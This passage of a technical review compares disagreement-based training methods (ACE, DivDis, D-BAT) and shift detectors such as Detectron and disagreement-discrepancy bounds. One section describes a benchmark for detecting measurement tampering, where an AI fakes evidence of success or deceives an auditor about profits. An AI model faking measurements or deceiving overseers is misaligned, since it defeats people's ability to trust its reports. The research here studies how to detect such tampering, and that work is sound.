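| Camel on grass | 5 | 90% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.66 |
| Cow on sand | 5 | 10% | 30% | 2.66 | 1.31 |
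| Camel on sand | 45 | 2% | 2% | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The five pictures with the lowest loss for (cow, camel) are the camels on grass, and for (camel, cow) they are the cows on sand. Training makes both heads more confident in those answers, which turns head 2 into an animal classifier. The other 90 pictures add nothing to the disagreement term, so the heads can agree on them without penalty.

The same mechanism can reinforce a bad start. If a faint pattern had lowered head 2's confidence in "cow" to 40% on five ordinary cows on grass, the loss for (cow, camel) there would be 0.53. ACE would choose those five pictures instead of the camels, and training would strengthen head 2's response to the pattern. Methods that train on their own guesses often have this problem. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) attributes the weak results of two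 such methods to spurious correlations, which produce wrong guesses that spread errors through training.

ACE raises the bound from zero in equal steps during training, so the heads start with the few pictures where disagreement is easiest. For datasets where one kind of disagreement is much rarer than the other, Daniels and colleagues rank both kinds together and keep the ten combinations of picture and answers with the lowest loss. In their version of CelebA, where hair colour coincides with gender in the source data, the two kinds make up 49% and 1% of the target pictures, so an even split would require five examples of the rare kind from a batch that contains about one.

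### When the true concepts minimise the loss

Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods by whether each disagreement loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that heads that match the true concepts minimize it. For balanced concepts, they prove that the DivDis loss is proper only at a mix rate of 0.5 and the D-BAT loss only at 1. The ACE loss is proper whenever the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate of that disagreement.

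The table shows what the true concepts would score if each head followed its concept with 99% confidence and both kinds of disagreement were equally common. The lowest possible score in every column is 0, and the scores of 0.02 are above 0 only because the heads are 99% confident instead of 100%.

| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.02 | 3.70 |
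| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The best mix rate for DivDis changes when the classes are unbalanced, because independent predictions then disagree at a different rate. On CelebA, Daniels and colleagues calculate that independent heads would disagree on 40% of images when the true mix rate is 10%, and on 75% when the true mix rate is also 75%.

These results suggest where brittle disagreement might come from, although Daniels and colleagues do not test this inference. If the concepts differ on 10 pictures in 100 and the loss is lowest at 50 disagreements, reaching that minimum requires 40 disagreements that do not come from the two concepts. For D-BAT the number is 90. These extra disagreements could come from faint patterns, which can separate pictures on which every visible concept agrees, or from plain errors. They may also not appear at all, because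 training can end with a higher disagreement loss, especially if that loss has a small weight.

ACE with a suitable bound removes this shortfall, which changes the outcome of the worked example. With a mix rate of 10% and a camera trace spread over 10,000 pixels, the DivDis loss was lower for the head that used the trace than for the head that used the animal. Under ACE with a bound of 0.1, both heads have a loss of 0.25 per chosen picture when paired with the background head, compared with 2.25 for a copy of the background head. Weight decay then favours the animal head, whose squared weights add up to 4, while the trace head's add up to 20.

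However, a proper loss allows other solutions to score as well as the true concepts. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training is also proper in this sense, though it does little to find the true concepts. ACE can even make a faint pattern easier to use, because the pattern has to be strong on only a few pictures. Suppose the trace is a single number that follows a bell curve across pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 50 grass pictures, the five with the most negative traces average about −0.18. A weight of 23 is enough to bring head 2's average output on those five to −2, whereas a trace of −0.1 requires a weight of 40.

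### Results at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 (ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5) on a two-dimensional toy problem, four image datasets and a set of sentence pairs. All had complete spurious correlations, and the mix rates ranged from 0.1 to 1. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when its bound was below the true mix rate but fairly close to it. DivDis and D-BAT were sensitive to the mix rate, as expected from the proofs.

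Too high a bound is not always harmful in practice, although this fits the arithmetic less well. On the more realistic datasets (Waterbirds, CelebA and the sentence pairs), ACE 0.5 had the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy across the mix rates, even though its bound was too high for some of them. Raising the bound gradually helped ACE 0.5 substantially at low mix rates, so the heads may have learned the concepts before the bound became excessive.

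They also used the original version of Waterbirds, in which a few source pictures show birds on the wrong background. The table gives the average accuracy of the head that best matches each concept, and the bird head's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
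| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

The background column shows most clearly what the heads disagree on. DivDis and ACE 0.5 recognise birds about equally well, but only ACE 0.5 has a head that closely follows the background. Its heads must therefore disagree mostly because one follows the bird and the other follows the background. DivDis's other head does not match the background on more than a quarter of the pictures, and the experiment does not show what it uses on those pictures.

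ACE 0.1 did much worse than ACE 0.5. Its bound was still valid, because the concepts differ on about half of the target pictures. But when the bound is too low, the disagreement term leaves out most of the conflicting pictures, and the heads may never separate the concepts on them.

D-BAT's average bird accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Its results were extremely poor when Daniels and colleagues chose training checkpoints by total validation loss, so they used accuracy on held-out source pictures instead. They suspect that D-BAT can "overfit" to the disagreement loss. The validation loss includes disagreement on held-out target pictures, so memorising individual training pictures would not explain a low value. If Daniels and colleagues are right, D-BAT learned a way to disagree that carried over to new pictures but matched neither concept. It could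 have used a faint signal in the target pictures or a visible difference between the datasets.

When Daniels and colleagues gave one head background labels for the source pictures, D-BAT's bird accuracy rose to 89.6%. They attribute this to a cleaner background head, which disagrees more strongly with a bird head on the target pictures.

### Inferring the bound from validation loss

Someone using ACE on new data may not know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues propose training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not clearly raise the validation loss. A bound above the true mix rate requires the heads to disagree on pictures where the concepts agree, which should be harder.

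This procedure also gives indirect evidence about brittle disagreement. If heads could easily use a faint pattern to disagree on any picture, the validation loss would stay low as the bound rose past the mix rate. In the worked example, the background head and the head that adds the trace have the same loss for every bound up to 0.5, whatever the mix rate of animal and background.

The validation loss was a very strong guide to the mix rate on the artificial image datasets and a moderately strong one on the real photographs. Extra disagreement apparently raised this loss, at least with the networks and training settings that Daniels and colleagues used. The evidence is weaker for real photographs, which are also more likely to contain traces of how someone made them. Daniels and colleagues knew the true mix rates and test results when they chose their threshold for a "clear" rise in the loss,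 so the threshold may not work as well on new data.

### Measurement tampering in language models

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to text, using a benchmark for catching AI systems that fake evidence of success. The benchmark, from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), provides trusted examples, where several measurements always match the real outcome, and untrusted ones, where someone may have tampered with the measurements. One dataset contains short programs that may remove a diamond from a vault, and the other contains stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits.

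The trusted examples have a complete spurious correlation between "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good". The two differ in roughly 10% of the untrusted examples, where every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. They never differ in the other direction, so Daniels and colleagues kept only this kind of disagreement in the ACE loss.

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine success ranks above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gets 0.5. The best method, which learns from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict each other, scored 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the programs and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Neither ACE nor DivDis used the untrusted measurements, which could be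 an advantage if a system tampers so well that its measurements never contradict each other.

The gap between ACE and DivDis fits the mix-rate argument, because the concepts differ on about a tenth of the examples and ACE used a bound of 0.1. But ACE also had information about the direction of the disagreement, so the mix rate may explain only part of the gap.

These results provide little evidence about invisible patterns, since nobody tested small changes to the text. The heads could also disagree easily by detecting hard code templates, because the trusted programs use only simple templates while the untrusted ones also use harder ones. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that this shift from easy to hard examples may make the heads disagree where the concepts agree. A head that changes its answer when it detects a hard template could still get some credit on the benchmark, because every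 successful fake among the diamond programs involves one.

Daniels and colleagues hope to apply ACE to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from a weaker model's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) finds that the stronger model gains noticeably less when the proportion of examples that break the correlation differs greatly between the labelled and unlabelled data. ACE relies on such a difference, because the labelled data in its main setting contain none of these examples. A related study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), tries ensembles of predictors where people can label only the easier examples, but it does not test ACE. No study from 2026 appears to have checked whether small perturbations remove the disagreement between ACE's heads.

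### Do sparse regions exclude faint patterns?

Training heads to be confident when they disagree might seem to protect against brittle features. Self-training methods like ACE usually rely on the cluster assumption, which is that data form clusters whose members share a label, with few examples between clusters. A decision boundary that runs through a cluster leaves the model unsure about many pictures, so rewarding confidence should push the boundary into a sparse region, such as the gap between cows and camels.

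The best theoretical support comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They study a linear model that combines a real signal, whose values form well-separated clusters, with a normally distributed spurious feature that is unrelated to the label in the target data. Training minimizes the average of exp(−|t|), where t is the model's output, which pushes outputs away from zero. They prove that this removes the model's reliance on the spurious feature if the starting classifier is fairly accurate on the target data and does not rely on that feature too much.

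Whether training increases or reduces the spurious weight depends on how much the classifier relies on the signal at the start. Suppose the signal contributes +4 or −4 to the output. Adding a spurious contribution with a standard deviation of 1 moves some pictures closer to the boundary and raises the average loss from 0.018 to 0.030, so training reduces the spurious weight. If the signal contributes nothing, doubling the standard deviation of the spurious contribution from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 0.52 to 0.34, so training increases the weight. Chen and colleagues describe this second case as a failure of the method. The simplicity bias puts many classifiers closer to the second case, and Daniels and colleagues note that the proof assumes a classifier that initially favours the intended feature.

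The proof also excludes data with very isolated clusters, and a faint pattern can form such clusters. In the worked example, the camera trace u is always +0.1 or −0.1 in the target pictures. The boundary of the head 2c + 40u is at u = −0.05 for grass pictures and u = +0.05 for sand pictures. No target pictures have these values, yet a change of 0.05 in u can take a picture across the boundary. A sparse region can be very narrow, and a large weight makes even a narrow gap produce a large difference in the model's output.

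If the trace instead varied smoothly around zero, the same boundary would pass through many pictures, and a loss that rewarded confidence on all of them would penalize it. But ACE's disagreement term covers only the chosen pictures, so a boundary could still pass through the rest of the target data without increasing that term.

Researchers in domain adaptation, who train models for a new setting without labels from it, found the same gap in the argument. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) explain in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that a classifier can be confident on every training picture while its boundary lies very close to them, because nothing prevents its prediction from changing abruptly nearby. So they added virtual adversarial training, which searches within a distance ε of each picture for the perturbation that changes the prediction most, then penalises that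 change.

In one of their tests, a network trained on labelled house numbers had to read handwritten digits, and adding this penalty raised its accuracy from 83.1% to 94.5%. The penalty helped on six of seven tasks. On the other, where the network trained on CIFAR-10 and was tested on a similar set of photographs, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Shu and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the gains do not show how large a perturbation the networks could withstand.

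High dimension makes the problem worse. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that a large feature space is mostly empty, so a wrong boundary can lie in many places and still give confident predictions. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) adds that adversarial examples can exist even when a model classifies the whole data manifold correctly.

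Low density does help in some cases. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example where moving the boundary into a sparser region improves accuracy under attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proves that self-training can produce robust classifiers in a simple model, but its practical method generates labels by self-training and then trains with an explicit robustness objective.

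The low-density argument alone therefore does not exclude non-robust features. Adding the penalty from virtual adversarial training to ACE could supply the missing constraint. For a grass picture with u = −0.1, a perturbation of length 0.05 changes the prediction of the head 2c + 40u by 0.33, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Shu and colleagues use, compared with about 0.0005 for the animal head 2s. The penalty would fall almost entirely on the head that uses the trace. A deep network that recognises the animal may also be sensitive to small perturbations, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice.

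### Disagreement over unrelated features

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads may still disagree "on the basis of unrelated features". They suggest addressing this with penalties from domain adaptation, such as one on the distance between the source and target distributions.

In the worked example, such a penalty would discourage the network from using u, which appears only in the target pictures. It might not affect v, the faint pattern that predicts the source labels, because v takes the values +0.1 and −0.1 equally often in both datasets. It could also discourage the network from representing both animal and background. These concepts always match in the source data but not in the target data, so features that capture both will be distributed differently in the two datasets. Shu and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently flexible network can make the two distributions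 match by transforming the target pictures arbitrarily, without learning features that work in the new setting.

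## Disagreement as an alarm for harmful change in the data

A hospital that uses a classifier needs to know when its patients or equipment have changed enough to make the classifier unreliable, often before anyone has labelled the new cases. One approach is to train a second classifier that fits the old data but contradicts the deployed one on the new data. If this is easy, the old data aren't enough to determine the right answers for the new cases. The second classifier is used only to measure disagreement, and nobody checks what the disagreement is about. If it comes from a pattern people can't see, the result is a false alarm or an error estimate too high to be useful.

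### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed a test called Detectron. It looks for covariate shift, a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. The test has four steps:

1. Copy the deployed model and train the copy further. On the source data it learns the labels, and on a small target sample it learns to avoid the deployed model's answers. Training stops early if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5%.
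2. Set aside the target inputs on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Continue until there are five copies or no inputs are left.
3. Record the disagreement rate, the share of the target sample that at least one copy contradicts.
4. Repeat the process 100 times with fresh source data in place of the target sample. Raise an alarm if the target's disagreement rate is higher than in 95 of these calibration runs.

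For a target input, the loss is the average of −log p over the labels the deployed model did not choose. With m target inputs, each of these losses has weight 1/(m + 1). Contradicting the model on all 50 inputs in a sample therefore counts for 50/51, slightly less than classifying one more source example correctly, so the source labels take priority.

A variant of the test replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, which measures how evenly the models' average prediction is spread over the labels. The table shows how often each test detected a real shift in samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with false alarms limited to 5%. The last column shows the best result among seven other tests at each sample size.

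| Shift | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to newly collected photographs | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 33%, 52%, 74% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, new hospital | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 42%, 62%, 89% |
| Heart-disease records, new countries | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

All three shifts were harmful. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the new photographs and from 93% to 81% at the new hospital. On the photographs, there is also some evidence that the copies tended to contradict the deployed model where it was wrong. As Ginsberg and colleagues added copies, accuracy rose on the inputs where all the models still agreed.

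### What calibration removes

Copies can learn to contradict the deployed model on familiar data too. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained them for too long, the disagreement rate approached 100% on both CIFAR-10 and the new photographs, which made the test useless. They recommend stopping training when the rate on familiar data is around 50%. Disagreement grows faster on shifted data, so the gap is still measurable at that point.

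The calibration runs correct for ways of disagreeing that are equally easy on both datasets, such as exploiting a flaw in the network that lets a copy change its answer on almost any picture. They do not correct for a faint pattern found only in the target data, such as the camera trace u in the worked example. Suppose the deployed model computes 2s, where s is the animal, and is right about every picture. A copy that computes 2s + 40u disagrees with it on half the target pictures and no source pictures, so Detectron would raise an alarm although the model makes no mistakes. Early stopping might prevent this, because the copy starts from the deployed model's weights and would have to develop a large weight on u.

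The theory behind Detectron does not rule out alarms over harmless changes. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a large enough difference in disagreement on unseen inputs implies that the data have changed, but not that the change is harmful. They also warn that Detectron is very sensitive to features that distinguish the datasets. When they tested it on a model trained only on light-skinned celebrities, it quickly raised an alarm for pictures of other people.

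### A harmless shift that raises an alarm

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, illustrate the same weakness with points in a plane. The data shift to the right, and the deployed classifier is perfect both before and after the shift. Because the source data do not cover the new region, a second classifier can have the same boundary as the deployed one within the source data but a different boundary in the new region. There it disagrees with the deployed classifier's correct predictions, which causes Detectron to raise a false alarm.

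Whether this alarm is false depends on what "harmful" means. Ginsberg and colleagues call a shift harmful if several models that do well on the source data disagree more often on the target data. By that definition the alarm is correct, because we can't tell from the source data alone which classifier is right. Amoukou and colleagues call a shift harmful only if the deployed model's error rises. The first definition is broader and suits an ambiguity detector better, but it becomes almost meaningless for very flexible models, since some pair of them will nearly always disagree over a faint pattern.

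Amoukou and colleagues also tested Detectron on health-survey records. When the sample contained no shift, Detectron still raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs with 100 records and in 1,493 of 1,700 runs with 1,000 records. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should have raised about 85 in each group. The illustration of a harmless shift cannot explain these alarms, because nothing had shifted, and the paper gives no other explanation. They may reflect a calibration problem in this experiment.

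With larger samples that did contain shifts, Detectron detected 96–98% of the harmful ones, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' method trains a second model to predict the deployed model's errors and raises an alarm when predicted large errors become more common. It detected 40–74% of harmful shifts, but only 2–4% of its alarms were false.

### Disagreement discrepancy

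Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how bad the deployed model's error could be. They train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with the deployed model on source data and disagrees with it on target data. For a deployed model h and a critic h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on target data) − (disagreement on source data)

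If the critic were the true labelling rule, y*, disagreement with it would simply be error. Therefore

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

Nobody knows y* on the target data. But the critic's training makes its discrepancy as large as possible, while the true rule was not chosen to make h look bad. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's, replacing y* with h′ gives an upper bound on the target error. (D-BAT rests on a similar worst-case argument, but keeps the second model as a possible classifier.)

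For example, suppose the model's source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source pictures and 35% of target pictures. The discrepancy is 30 percentage points, so the bound is 40%, plus an allowance for having only a sample of each dataset:

√[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target pictures, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail. The allowance is 4.8 points with 5,000 pictures of each kind and δ = 0.01, but it rises to 18.9 points with only 68 target pictures, as in the smallest test by Rosenfeld and Garg.

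### Why the critic is linear

An unrestricted critic could agree with the model on every source picture and contradict it on every target picture. The bound would then be at least 100%, which is trivially true and useless. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true labelling rule never follows this pattern, because the deployed model would then have 0% accuracy on the target data.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore freeze the deployed network and restrict the critic to a linear function of either the features in the network's last hidden layer or its logits, the scores it gives to each label. They expect some linear critic to match or exceed the true rule's discrepancy, because earlier research found that linear classifiers on such features can do well even after large shifts.

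The worked example shows the benefits and drawbacks of this restriction. Suppose the deployed model predicts from the background c, and that c, the animal s and the trace u are independent in the target data. The model makes no errors on the source data. Its target error is 50% if the labels refer to the animal and 0% if they refer to the background. The table gives the bound for four kinds of critic, ignoring the sampling allowance.

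| What the critic can use | A critic with the largest discrepancy | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function of the model's output | 2c | 0% |
| Linear function of c and s | 2s | 50% |
| Linear function of c, s and u | −2c + 3s + 20u | 75% |
| Any function of c, s and u | 2c(1 − 200u²) | 100% |

A critic that uses only the model's output cannot detect the animal, so its bound of 0% would miss the failure on half the target pictures. A critic that can also use the animal gives a bound of 50%, which is correct if the labels refer to the animal. Access to the trace raises the bound further, but the extra disagreement is meaningless. A critic with access to more information therefore misses fewer real failures but finds more meaningless disagreement.

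Ginsberg and colleagues found the same trade-off in a two-dimensional example whose true boundary was a quadratic curve. With straight boundaries, no classifier that fitted the source data could disagree with the deployed model, even on distant target points. With quadratic boundaries, classifiers could disagree with it on distant points but not on nearby ones. With cubic or more complex boundaries, they could disagree with it on both.

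### How tight and how reliable the bound was

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and true error, and how often the true error was no higher than predicted. It has separate results for networks given domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that distinguish source from target data.

| Method | Average gap, other training | Valid | Average gap, domain-adversarial | Valid |
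|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% | 19.2 points | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 9.4 points | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 6.4 points | 41.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points | 18.3% |

The last method, which estimates error from the deployed model's confidence, came closest on average for ordinary networks but usually underestimated the error. Restricting the critic to logits instead of features almost halved the average gap and made the bound only slightly less reliable on those networks. When Rosenfeld and Garg instead limited the critic to fewer and fewer principal components of the features, the bound kept falling and eventually became invalid for many shifts.

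These tests do not include a complete spurious correlation like the one in the worked example, where the logits may carry no information about the intended concept. The 98.9% figure is therefore weak evidence that a critic that uses logits would detect that kind of failure.

Domain-adversarial training makes the bound less reliable because it removes the information the critic needs. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be turned into a detector that tells source from target data with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so a discrepancy of 0.6 implies 80% accuracy. Training that makes the datasets hard to tell apart must therefore make the discrepancy small, whether or not the model's predictions on the target data are correct. Daniels and colleagues suggested a similar penalty to stop ACE's heads from disagreeing over unrelated features. Applied to a critic, such a penalty can hide real failures along with the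 meaningless disagreement.

### Losses that leave disagreement unfound

Counting disagreements does not produce a useful gradient, so training uses a smooth loss instead. Such a loss is called Bayes consistent if minimising it maximises the discrepancy, given unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the losses used by Ginsberg and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and Garg are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels.

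Suppose there are ten labels, and the deployed model labels a certain kind of picture "frog". These pictures are twice as common in the target data as in the source data. Contradicting the model therefore gains twice as much on the target data as it loses on the source data, so the ideal critic chooses another label. But Detectron's loss favors spreading the critic's probability evenly over the other nine labels. If the two datasets have equal weight, the loss is lowest when "frog" has a probability of 1/3 and each other label has about 7%. "Frog" is still the critic's top label, so the critic agrees with the model.

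With ten labels, this happens for any picture that is between 1 and 9 times as common in the target data as in the source data. For the loss Rosenfeld and Garg use, the range is 1 to 1.8 times. In both cases the critic finds too little disagreement, which can make the error bound too low.

Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the deployed model's answer. How the critic divides the remaining probability does not affect the loss. Their proof that this loss is consistent for any number of labels appears to have a gap, because it assumes that a critic's top answer has a probability above 1/2, which need not be true with more than two labels. In the frog example, the even split also minimises the new loss and the critic still answers "frog", so the loss allows the critic to disagree but does not force it to.

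The experiments are better evidence for the new loss. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it reached the largest discrepancy in almost 80%. This shows that it optimises disagreement better, but not that the extra disagreement is meaningful. More usefully, the error bound failed for 6 networks with domain-adversarial training, compared with 13 under the older loss. The new loss also improved Detectron on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With ten patients per sample, the score for telling shifted from unshifted samples rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing.

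*ODD* (2025) takes the opposite approach and aims to reduce disagreement where the source and target data overlap. In tests on two-dimensional artificial data, critics trained by Rosenfeld and Garg's method began to contradict the deployed model on source data as the overlap grew, while the *ODD* critics kept agreeing with it. This is a sensible way to remove meaningless disagreement, because the source labels already show whether the model is right in the overlap. It would not help with the camera trace, which separates every target picture from the source data even though the pictures look alike.

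### Non-robust features in a frozen network

A linear critic can still use any non-robust feature that the frozen network has learned, and the relabelling experiments suggest there are many. If the faint pattern v from the worked example reaches the network's last layer, a linear critic can use v alone to fit every source label while disagreeing with an animal classifier on half the target pictures.

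Freezing the network protects better against the trace u. Nothing in ordinary training rewards amplifying u, so a critic would need large weights to use it. None of these studies tested whether an imperceptible perturbation could remove a critic's disagreements.

Marchant and colleagues attacked the error bound with small perturbations. In a share of the target pictures, they changed each pixel by up to 4/255, choosing changes that made the deployed model wrong and the critic agree with it. They retrained the critic during the attack. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 model on the newly collected photographs.

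| Share of pictures attacked | True error | Bound, new loss | Bound, older loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 28.7% | 19.4% |
| 12.5% | 15.1% | 28.5% | 21.4% |
| 25% | 21.9% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 35.7% | 28.5% | 20.2% |

The true error almost quadrupled while both bounds barely changed, so both were too low at the highest attack rate. These figures come from single runs, and Marchant and colleagues caution against relying on individual datasets. But across the eight datasets they attacked, the bound increasingly underestimated the error as the share of attacked pictures rose. The new loss produced the fewest failures at every attack rate.

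A likely reason is that the critic takes the deployed model's logits as input, so a perturbation that corrupts the logits affects both the model and the critic. Invisible patterns that can cause a false alarm can therefore also hide a real failure, at least when an attacker chooses the perturbations. The attack experiments used only logit-based critics, so it is unclear whether a critic with more information would have detected the failure.
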